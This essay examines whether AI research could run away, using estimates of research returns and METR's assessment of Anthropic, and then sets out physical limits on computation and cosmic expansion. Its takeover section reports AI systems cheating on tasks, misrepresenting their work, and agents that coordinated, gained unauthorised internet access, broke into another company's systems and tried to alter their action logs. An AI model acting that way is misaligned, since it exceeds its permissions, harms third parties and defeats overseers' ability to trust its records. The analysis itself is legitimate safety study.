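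The choice of scale can also change the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but these ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning, so the odds themselves have grown exponentially.

Some measures can even reach infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers, for example, measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine's success rate reaches 100 per cent. Ord thinks the same is true of a popular measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that systems can complete, judged by how long people take to do them. A system could score infinitely high on this measure and still lack human abilities such as learning from a few examples.

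### How large the returns are

The best available estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose results Chan and colleagues report. In three areas of AI research, their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1 at which growth would accelerate. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide, and in two of the areas they extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

The estimates could be too high because AI companies rapidly increased their computing power over the same years, and some of the progress credited to better ideas may have depended on that increase. The estimates could also be too low because they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting paper authors in each area, a rough proxy that could bias the result in either direction. On balance, the estimates point towards an explosion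 under full automation, but not strongly enough to rule out the opposite.

Full automation would add a lot of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. An automated researcher might use 500,000 tokens for a day's work, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

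These researchers would need computing power for experiments, and it is unclear how far extra research labour can replace it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more research labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing power, but if it is below 1, that supply limits progress.

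They got opposite answers from two models. In the first, research needs computing power in general. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. In the second, research needs experiments nearly as large as a company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero, so extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing. Better software would not remove this limit, because it makes the experiments and the training runs cheaper by the same proportion.

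Under the second model, software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. However, they had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit the result could be badly wrong.

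There is even less data on other limits. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain the current pace of progress. AI can instead learn from its own attempts where a computer can check the results, which suits AI research better than biology. Long training runs, which now take three months or more, are an obvious candidate for Ord's minimum generation time. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

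### The speed-up at Anthropic

Until recently, almost all of this evidence was indirect. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment based on eleven weeks of access to internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its main result, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

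So the feedback that Good described exists and is already large. But a doubling of speed does not establish whether r is above 1, because r describes what happens once AI does all the research. At Anthropic, people still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant. If AI assistance doubled the pace once and had no further effect, progress would follow a faster exponential. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time, which is consistent with both the early part of a runaway and partial automation that has not yet run into a bottleneck.

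In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, overall progress would only about double if the speed-up applied to 55 per cent of the work and the rest went no faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code instead. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculated that this implies more than twice the research output per person. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

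METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in this. It also noted that the doubling could be an overestimate, because its index covers tasks with easily checked answers and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot easily judge these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He defended the cuts by saying that the details could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

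Field and colleagues conducted their interviews a year before METR's assessment. Researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews and mentioned computing power as a limit in 11. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the choosing to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

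The more sceptical academics often expected automated research to need new breakthroughs. Company researchers attributed their confidence to having seen earlier objections fail first-hand, while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Both explanations are plausible. The participants' readiness to discuss an intelligence explosion is also weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem, because the definition they heard required only self-sustaining exponential growth, which is possible at r = 1.

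### From capability to takeover

Runaway growth alone would not put machines in charge. For people to lose control, AI systems would also need aims that conflict with what people want, and would have to pursue those aims even when people object. They would need the means to act, such as access to computers, money or equipment, and people would have to fail to notice or stop them in time.

Some evidence supports the premise about aims. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take security tests separately began coordinating with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. The incident shows that capable systems can break serious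 rules during a task, but it does not establish the much stronger assumption that they have a lasting aim to take power from people.

Intelligence alone also does not give a system the means to act. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligent system would still need knowledge it may not have, and would have to turn that knowledge into control over the world. In his simulations, agents search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. Making each test take 100 times as long slows even an agent that always picks the best available hypothesis by a factor of about 95. In a digital setting, requiring outside permission for some steps cuts a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

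These results partly follow from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects which test an agent chooses but never how long the test takes. But a cleverer scientist can sometimes design a quicker experiment. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker where everything happens on computers, which includes most AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face.

People may be losing the ability to stop such systems. Chan and colleagues say that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise other AI. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise to spot problems. A system with bad aims could pass those aims on to its successors. But AI could also speed up safety research, and systems may surpass people in a few fields long before they do so in general, which would leave more time to respond.

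Rapid growth makes all of this harder by leaving less time, but takeover and runaway growth can each happen without the other. People could gradually hand over so many decisions to slowly improving systems that they could no longer take those decisions back. An intelligence explosion could also produce systems that faithfully do what their operators want, in which case the operators would gain the power.

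## How much one piece of matter can compute

Kurzweil projects the growth of computing by extending a past trend, but physical limits provide a separate check on his projection. The energy, size and temperature of a piece of matter limit how fast it can compute, how much information it can store and how little heat it can give off. Today's machines are so far from these limits that engineers can mostly ignore them, but Kurzweil's figures for 2100 are large enough for the limits to matter.

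### How energy limits speed

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move into a state that a measurement can tell apart from the old one with certainty. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E counts only the energy above the system's lowest possible level. If every logical operation involves one such change, a computer can perform at most

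2E/πħ operations per second.

That is about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. The machine must contain this energy but need not use it up.

Cao, Chen and Li (2008), in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem*, set out the proof. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. If level n has energy Eₙ and a share pₙ of the combination, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

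F(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ).

The overlap F begins at 1 and must fall to 0 before a measurement can reliably distinguish the two states. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to the real part of F gives Re F ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im F. When F is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1 and t must be at least πħ/2E.

Splitting the work among many processors does not raise the limit. Lloyd pointed out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that if N logic gates share the energy equally, each runs N times slower than a single gate using all of it, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

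### How size and entropy limit memory

A computer with W possible states can hold log₂ W bits. In physics, the corresponding quantity is entropy, k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits the entropy of anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. With c as the speed of light, the maximum number of bits is

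2πRE/(ħc ln 2).

Borsten and Kim (2026) give a simpler form of the limit in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*. In units where ħ and c equal 1, the natural logarithm of the number of memory states is at most about π times the computer's energy times its diameter.

The bound for a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches it, and anything less dense holds far less information.

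### How erasing information produces heat

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The basic laws of motion never merge two different pasts into one, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

kT ln 2 joules.

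Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, according to Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). The paper adds that an experiment confirmed this limit, known as Landauer's principle, in 2012. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) stresses that the limit applies to any calculation, because every computation has to run on some physical system. The minimum heat is proportional to the temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin could erase about a hundred times as many bits with the same energy, if its surroundings were that cold too.

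### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying that by 2/πħ gives a maximum speed of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

To use all of this energy for computing, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation. Radiation at temperature T in a volume V has energy E = π²V(kT)⁴/(15ħ³c³), so 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in a litre means a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. Lloyd rounds this to a billion and compares the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The radiation's entropy is 4E/3T, and dividing that by k ln 2 gives about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than the Bekenstein bound allows.

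Each bit would change about 10¹⁹ times a second, or about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the laptop. Distant parts would therefore have to work almost independently.

Getting rid of errors would be harder still. Lloyd calculated that the laptop would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, about the Sun's power output. He concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed. The calculation therefore sets an upper limit, which Lloyd says people might never reach.

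Matter that stays intact has a much lower limit. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit, and ordinary electrical forces between particles can change each bit 10¹⁵ times a second, the total is 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Kurzweil calls this "cold" computing, as opposed to the "hot" computing of the ultimate laptop. In his 2005 book he put the cold limit at 10⁴² operations per second per kilogram, a hundred times Lloyd's figure.

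### How far today's chips are from the limits

Nvidia rates the H100, an AI chip it released in 2022, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit arithmetic operations per second, drawing up to 700 watts. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram is more than 10³⁵ times higher. Newer chips are faster, but not by enough to matter for this comparison.

This comparison understates the chip's speed a little, because one arithmetic operation consists of many elementary ones. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a 5-nanometre-generation transistor gives off about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation. At that rate, 700 watts would power at most 7 × 10¹⁸ transistor operations per second, which still leaves a gap of a factor of about 10³². Lloyd gives two reasons for such gaps: nearly all the energy in a computer is locked up in the mass of its particles, and conventional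 machines use huge numbers of electrons to store each bit, which makes them reliable and easier to manufacture.

The heat limit is much closer. At room temperature, 700 watts would be enough to erase 2.5 × 10²³ bits per second, about 35,000 times the number of transistor operations it can power.

Present chip technology probably can't close even that smaller gap. Markov put the practical minimum supply voltage at about 0.2 volts, a fifth of what chips used in 2014. Since the energy of a switching operation grows with the square of the voltage, reaching that minimum would cut that energy by a factor of about 25. He thought some circuits could cut it by a factor of 100 by running more slowly. Wires also matter, because they and the amplifiers along them used 30 to 60 per cent of a chip's energy.

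Making transistors smaller eventually stops helping. Electrons can tunnel through a barrier if it is too thin or too low, so a narrower switch needs a higher barrier to stay reliably off. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) gives the necessary energy as 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules for a switch one nanometre wide, about twice the Landauer limit. A switch a tenth of a nanometre wide needs a hundred times as much.

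Markov considered limits like Lloyd's too loose to constrain practical computers. By his account, Lloyd's limits would let Moore's law continue for 150 years, whereas the chip industry's roadmap projected ten to twenty years from 2014. The distance to the physical limits is therefore weak evidence of how long growth will last.

### The mass that Kurzweil's projection needs

Dividing Kurzweil's figures for 2100 by the limits per kilogram gives the mass of computer he would need.

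| Projected speed in 2100 | Hot limit (5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per kg) | Kurzweil's cold limit (10⁴² per kg) | Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter (10⁴⁰ per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶⁰ operations per second for $1,000 | 2 × 10⁹ kg | 10¹⁸ kg | 10²⁰ kg |
| 10⁶⁹ operations per second for $1 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁸ kg | 10²⁷ kg | 10²⁹ kg |

At the hot limit, the $1,000 computer consists of two million tonnes of matter converted entirely into radiation. At Kurzweil's cold limit, it has the mass of an asteroid about 90 kilometres across, or more than 400 kilometres across at Lloyd's lower figure. It is hard to see how anyone could buy and organise that much matter for $1,000.

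At Kurzweil's cold limit, the trillion-dollar computer needs 10²⁷ kilograms of matter, about six times his figure for all the matter heavier than helium in the solar system outside the Sun. A factor of six is small in a calculation this rough, and a modest improvement on that limit would close the gap. At Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, however, the computer would need 600 times as much matter as is available, or about a twentieth of the mass of the Sun.

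On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10⁴² operations per second by about 2078, which would require a kilogram of matter running at his limit for cold computers. After that, the curve can continue only if $1,000 buys rapidly growing amounts of matter or if computers run hot. By about 2090, the curve also passes the limit for a kilogram of pure radiation.

If growth continued at the slower rate seen since 2005, a trillion dollars would buy about 10⁴⁰ operations per second in 2100, which one kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle supply. The physical limits therefore allow another century of exponential growth at the recent rate, but they would prevent the accelerating growth that Kurzweil projected unless computers became hot or extremely massive.

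### Computing without erasing

To reach even the cold limit, a computer would have to avoid erasing bits in nearly all its operations. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, 10⁴² operations per second would release almost 3 × 10²¹ watts from one kilogram, about 16,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Reversible computing does this by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. The NOT operation, which swaps 0 and 1, is already reversible, but AND is not, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The Toffoli gate solves this with three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, which the gate preserves.

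In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run in reversible steps. The computer can recycle the extra bits this produces instead of accumulating them. Lloyd compares the energy in such a machine to an investment, because each gate takes energy from a store such as a battery and returns it after the operation.

*A technological capability scale* notes that the Margolus–Levitin speed limit sets no minimum on the energy an operation uses up, because a reversible device can recover the energy it holds. Some problems also need very few irreversible steps. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) finds that a quantum computer searching 2ⁿ possibilities needs irreversible steps only to prepare the machine and read out the answer. With n = 128, the minimum heat from those steps is less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules at room temperature, whereas a conventional machine that erased one bit per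 attempt would need about 10¹⁸ joules.

Errors limit the energy saving. Stray heat or radiation will sometimes flip a bit, and correcting it means moving the unwanted information out of the computer, which takes at least the Landauer minimum of energy per bit. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the computer could store a record of its errors instead, but its memory would keep filling with useless bits. Either the energy used or the memory filled grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however rare the errors are.

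If a one-kilogram cold computer can get rid of a kilowatt of heat at room temperature, it can discard one bit for every 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, an error that occurs with probability ε adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of disorder per operation, so to stay within that limit, fewer than about one operation in 10²⁰ can go wrong. Ten times the cooling would allow only about ten times as many errors. The bounds don't show that anyone can build hardware this reliable that also changes every atom's state 10¹⁵ times a second or more.

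Few practical results existed when Markov reviewed the field. Some superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 kelvin, had run below the Landauer limit, but they apparently did not work at large sizes. Reversible logic also did little to help ordinary chips, because they lost so much of their energy in wires.

*Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) showed that if the mechanism that applies a computer's gates behaves classically, the computer's speed can grow at most with the square root of its power, so doubling the speed takes at least four times the power. With a quantum control mechanism, speed can in theory grow almost in proportion to power, even if the computer runs ordinary programs.

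### Jordan's objection to the speed limit

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can reach a distinguishable state. Lloyd's limit also assumes that every operation requires such a change. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, rejected that assumption and described a machine to which it does not apply.

A conventional computer running a program of G gates passes through a new distinguishable state with each gate. Jordan adds a clock that records which gate comes next and puts it into a superposition, a quantum combination of many readings, which behaves like a wave about G steps wide moving along the program. Jordan also adds idle steps before and after the real gates, so that the wave can start where no gate has acted and finish where all of them have. Because the wave is so wide, it overlaps heavily with its own recent positions, so the whole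 machine passes through only about three distinguishable states, however long the program is. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the order of the gates stays fixed. In one worked example, there is at least an 88 per cent chance that the machine has completed every gate when someone reads the result.

The wave's energy falls in proportion to 1/G², while the rate of operations falls only in proportion to 1/G. The ratio of rate to energy therefore grows without limit as programs get longer, which breaks the rule that speed is at most a fixed multiple of energy. Longer programs still run at a lower rate, however. A variant keeps the rate constant, but it shrinks only the spread of the energy and leaves the average well above the minimum. Jordan left open whether the rate could grow without limit if both the energy and the strength of the forces between components stayed bounded. It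 was also unknown whether such a machine could tolerate noise.

Other work from the same year supports the objection. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, found that Lloyd's derivation covers only gates that turn each state into one fully distinguishable from it, as in a classical computer. Quantum gates can make much smaller changes, for which Cottrell and Montero knew of no useful limit. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gave an example of a single quantum bit solving a problem faster than the limit on classical hardware permits. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also reports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine computing speed.

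Later papers have not settled the matter. Reilly and Lloyd still infer a maximum number of operations from the time it takes to flip one bit, the step Jordan disputes. Woods likewise derives limits by assuming that the computer passes through a sequence of distinguishable states.

Jordan doubted that the universe permits unlimited computing speed, and suggested that a limit would return if information density and signal speed are both limited. Two bits cannot interact in less time than a signal takes to pass between them. In a litre that contains 10²⁵ atoms with one bit each, neighbours are about half a nanometre apart, and light crosses that distance in 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. This allows a total of a few times 10⁴² operations per second, just above Kurzweil's cold limit. The mass check on Kurzweil's projection therefore still roughly holds under Jordan's objection, as long as the computer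 is made of ordinary matter. The hot limit is less secure because it is based only on energy.

A person could also use relativity to wait less for a result, by leaving a computer running, travelling at enormous acceleration and returning after much more time had passed for the computer. Borsten and Kim show that quantum effects limit this speed-up, because an accelerating traveller feels heat and can survive only so high a temperature. For a traveller at room temperature, the natural logarithm of the speed-up factor can be at most about 10¹⁴ for every second of the journey. This limit is too loose to matter in practice, but it rules out the infinite speed-ups that some solutions of general relativity seem to offer. The computer itself runs no faster, so the method adds nothing to Kurzweil's totals.

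### Why more operations need not mean more intelligence

Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ operations per second. A kilogram of matter at his cold limit would perform 10¹⁶ times as many. This comparison assumes that the operations do something useful. Reilly and Lloyd count the chemical bonds that form and break in a human body and get 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per second, about as many as all the world's electronic computers perform. Kurzweil's figure for one brain is only 10¹⁶. Most of the body's operations keep cells alive and contribute nothing to solving problems.

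The time signals take to travel also limits how many operations can contribute to one answer. Markov describes a 1988 result for computers that fill three-dimensional space. In t steps, a signal can reach a number of processors proportional to t³, and each of them can perform t steps, so at most about t⁴ operations can contribute. A calculation that takes 10²⁰ steps on one processor therefore needs at least about 10⁵ steps, however many processors are available. Reading out the results also takes time. Lloyd notes that reading a 10²³-bit memory one bit at a time would take thousands of years, even at a trillion bits per second.

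Learning can use almost any amount of computing. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, analysed a very general method of finding patterns in data by searching through possible programs. If the shortest program that describes the pattern has H bits, the search time grows in proportion to 2ᴴ, so each extra bit doubles it. Without prior knowledge, a search of 10¹²⁰ operations, Lloyd's estimate of the number the whole universe has performed so far, is guaranteed to find only programs of up to about 400 bits, the length of 50 typed characters. A year's search would be guaranteed to find programs of up to about 75 bits on an H100 and about 190 bits on the ultimate laptop.

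Real AI systems learn far more complicated patterns than that because they exploit regularities in their data and build on what they have already learned. Özkural also stresses the value of learning in small steps. This suggests that better methods can achieve what no realistic increase in speed could.

Some problems probably stay hard for any method. The known exact methods for many scheduling and circuit design tasks take exponentially longer as the problem grows, at least in the worst cases. The conjecture that P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved when Markov wrote, implies that this is unavoidable. If each additional item doubles the work, a computer 10³⁵ times faster can handle only about 116 more items. Quantum computers would not change the conjecture.

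Good approximations are often enough. Markov mentions that computers can efficiently find near-shortest routes through a set of points on a map. But for some other problems, finding an accurate approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, no matter how fast the computer runs.

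## How distance and cosmic expansion limit a universe-scale computer

The limits on a kilogram of matter also apply to larger amounts, so physicists can estimate what all the matter in the universe could compute. There is enough matter for Epoch Six, but it is spread over enormous distances, and most of it is already out of reach.

### What all the matter could compute

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), asked how much computing could have happened since the Big Bang. He counted the matter within the distance that light has had time to travel, a volume of roughly c³t³ for a universe of age t. If the density of matter is ρ, its energy is ρc⁵t³, and dividing that by ħ gives a maximum rate, as for the ultimate laptop. Multiplying the rate by the age gives

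ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations.

To estimate memory, he treated all this matter as radiation. The number of bits is then the number of operations to the power ¾, or 10⁹⁰. Both figures ignore factors such as 2π. He estimated that all the computers built by then had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Kurzweil's figure of 10⁹⁰ operations per second does not fit these results. The universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old, so 10¹²⁰ operations average about 10¹⁰³ per second. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil says that Lloyd got 10⁹⁰ by dividing the energy of the universe by the Planck constant, but that division also gives more than 10¹⁰⁰. In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil correctly used 10⁹⁰ as a number of bits. The book uses it both as a number of bits and as a rate, so he probably confused the two.

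The mistake makes his target too low, but correcting it would change his dates very little. His fitted curve would reach 10¹⁰³ only about eleven years after 10⁹⁰. At the slower growth seen since 2005, that increase would take nearly sixty years.

The lower target is also more realistic, because reaching 10¹⁰³ would mean using all the energy contained in matter. Kurzweil counts 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe. If they are hydrogen atoms, their total mass is about 10⁵³ kilograms, and they could perform about 10⁹⁵ operations per second at his limit for cold computers. A hundred-thousandth of them would be enough for 10⁹⁰ operations per second.

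### One mind or many

The parts of a universe-scale computer can work together only as fast as signals travel between them, and a total count of operations leaves out this limit. Even in the one-litre ultimate laptop, distant parts have to work almost independently. Lloyd (2001) notes in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* that compressing the laptop would let its parts work more closely together, until it collapsed into a black hole.

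Spreading a computer out makes communication across it slower relative to the speed of its bits. If each bit in a galaxy-wide computer changes 10¹⁵ times a second, as in Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, it changes more than 10²⁷ times while light crosses the Galaxy.

Suppose a simple thought takes half a second and a signal takes a hundredth of a second to cross the brain. Signals can then cross the brain fifty times during one thought. The table shows how long fifty crossings would take at the speed of light in larger systems.

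| Size of the mind | One crossing | Fifty crossings |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 0.01 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| The Earth | 0.04 seconds | 2 seconds |
| The orbit of Neptune | 8 hours | 17 days |
| The Galaxy | 100,000 years | 5 million years |
| From here to the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 125 million years |

By this measure, a mind that thinks at human speed can be no larger than about the size of the Moon. A mind that filled the Galaxy would have had time for fewer than 3,000 simple thoughts since the Big Bang. The number fifty is only a guess, but even light takes about twenty times as long as recorded history to cross the Galaxy once.

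Faster hardware would make signal delays between distant parts of the system feel longer. If local minds thought a million times faster than people do, the 100,000 years a signal takes to cross the Galaxy would feel to them like 100 billion years.

A mind the size of a planet could still be extremely powerful. Kurzweil's 2005 book describes Zeus, a computer designed on paper by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. It would be made of carbon, have nearly twice the mass of the Earth, and perform up to 10⁶¹ operations per second, which is 10³⁵ times Kurzweil's figure for all human brains. A civilization could build many such machines that exchange results. Communication delays would barely slow work that divides into independent pieces, such as searching through possible designs.

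In his talk, Kurzweil left open whether the intelligence that fills the universe would be one being or many. He also said the universe would manipulate everything "according to its will". If nothing travels faster than light, there would have to be many minds, and none could know what distant ones currently wanted. Kurzweil's hope of avoiding this limit depends on shortcuts through space, such as wormholes, or on changing the speed of light.

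### How much of the universe is still in reach

Gravity holds individual galaxies and small groups of galaxies together, but the space between groups expands, so the distance between them grows while a signal travels. In the standard model of cosmology, this expansion is accelerating because of dark energy, a form of energy that fills empty space.

Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to today. In a short time dt, light travels a distance c dt, which corresponds to c dt/a on a map of where galaxies are now. The furthest galaxy that light leaving today can ever reach is therefore at a present distance of

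∫ c dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future.

If space keeps doubling in size at regular intervals, then on a map that expands with space, light covers half as much distance in each interval as in the one before. The total distance it can cover on that map is therefore finite, even if it travels forever, and this limit is called the cosmological event horizon.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit of reach at 16.5 billion light years. People can observe matter that is now up to 46.4 billion light years away, so less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in view are still in reach. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of the distant universe, are already beyond that limit. Nothing sent now can ever reach them, although light they emitted long ago still arrives here.

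Light can still reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, because expansion also carries the light forward as it travels.

About three galaxies pass out of reach each year, and roughly 20 billion remain. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion, so a delay of a thousand years would lose only about one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies.

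Anyone who wants an answer sent back can use only part of the reachable region. A traveller at the speed of light can return only from places less than about 8 billion light years away, which is half the distance to the horizon. That region has an eighth of the reachable volume and contains about half a per cent of the galaxies now in view. Reaching its edge would take about 12 billion years. Ord points out that explorers who go further can never come back or send a report that reaches home.

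Even this region will break up. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to travel between groups of galaxies. The Milky Way will be left with the other members of its Local Group, of which Ord counts 54. At Kurzweil's limit for cold computers, a computer performing 10⁹⁰ operations per second would need 10⁴⁸ kilograms of matter, about a million times as much ordinary matter as the Local Group probably contains. Unless its builders had first gathered that matter together, the computer would split into pieces that could never communicate again.

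### How cheaply a civilization could spread

Within these limits, spreading to other galaxies may take surprisingly little energy. The strongest case for this is *Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Sandberg and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong. In their plan, self-replicating machines take apart Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries fuel for braking and a small machine that can copy itself from local material. On arrival, it builds more probes, which spread through the galaxy.

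The title refers to the energy budget of about 8 × 10³⁰ joules, which a civilization that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could gather in about six hours. At its present rate, the world would take about 13 billion years to use that much energy.

The number of galaxies the probes can reach depends strongly on their speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies. At 80 per cent the number falls to about 760 million, and at 50 per cent to about 116 million. Their totals are lower than Ord's partly because they assume fewer galaxies in a given volume. Halving the speed reduces the number so sharply because expansion also slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes.

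The energy figure is plausible. Six hours of sunlight divided among 4 billion galaxies leaves about 2 × 10²¹ joules for each. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, so a perfectly efficient launcher could send more than three tonnes to each galaxy. Braking fuel would take up much of that mass, and real launchers would waste energy, but the plan would still be reasonable if it needed six years of sunlight instead of six hours.

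The engineering assumptions are much harder to accept. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs a few grams and still works after billions of years in space. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a collision with a one-milligram grain of dust would release as much energy as about 130 tonnes of TNT. The space between galaxies is very empty, but the probes would also have to pass through dustier space as they left one galaxy and entered another.

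The plan would make Kurzweil's expansion possible without new physics. It would take billions of years, which he accepts is unavoidable if there is no way around the speed of light. The launch might take only hours, but the senders would never learn what happened to most of the probes.

### How long the computing can last

A civilization that has gathered its matter then has to make its energy last. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could think forever on a finite supply of energy. Cosmologists at the time expected the expansion of the universe to keep slowing. In such a universe, the background temperature falls towards zero, so a computer can keep cooling.

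Dyson assumed that a creature's rate of thought is proportional to its temperature T, and its power use to T². A colder creature therefore thinks more slowly but gets more thought out of each joule. Cold bodies radiate waste heat slowly, which limits how quickly the creature can cool and forces it to hibernate for a growing share of the time.

Suppose that a society's temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall as t^(−α), where t is time. Its total thought is then proportional to ∫ t^(−2α) dt and its total energy use to ∫ t^(−3α) dt. If α is between ⅓ and ½, total thought grows without limit while total energy use stays finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

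Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which undermines this plan. Accelerating expansion creates an event horizon, which gives off very faint radiation, much as a black hole does. The temperature of this radiation is ħH/2πk, where H is the eventual rate of expansion, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The universe cannot cool below that temperature, so erasing a bit will always take at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy can erase only a finite number of bits.

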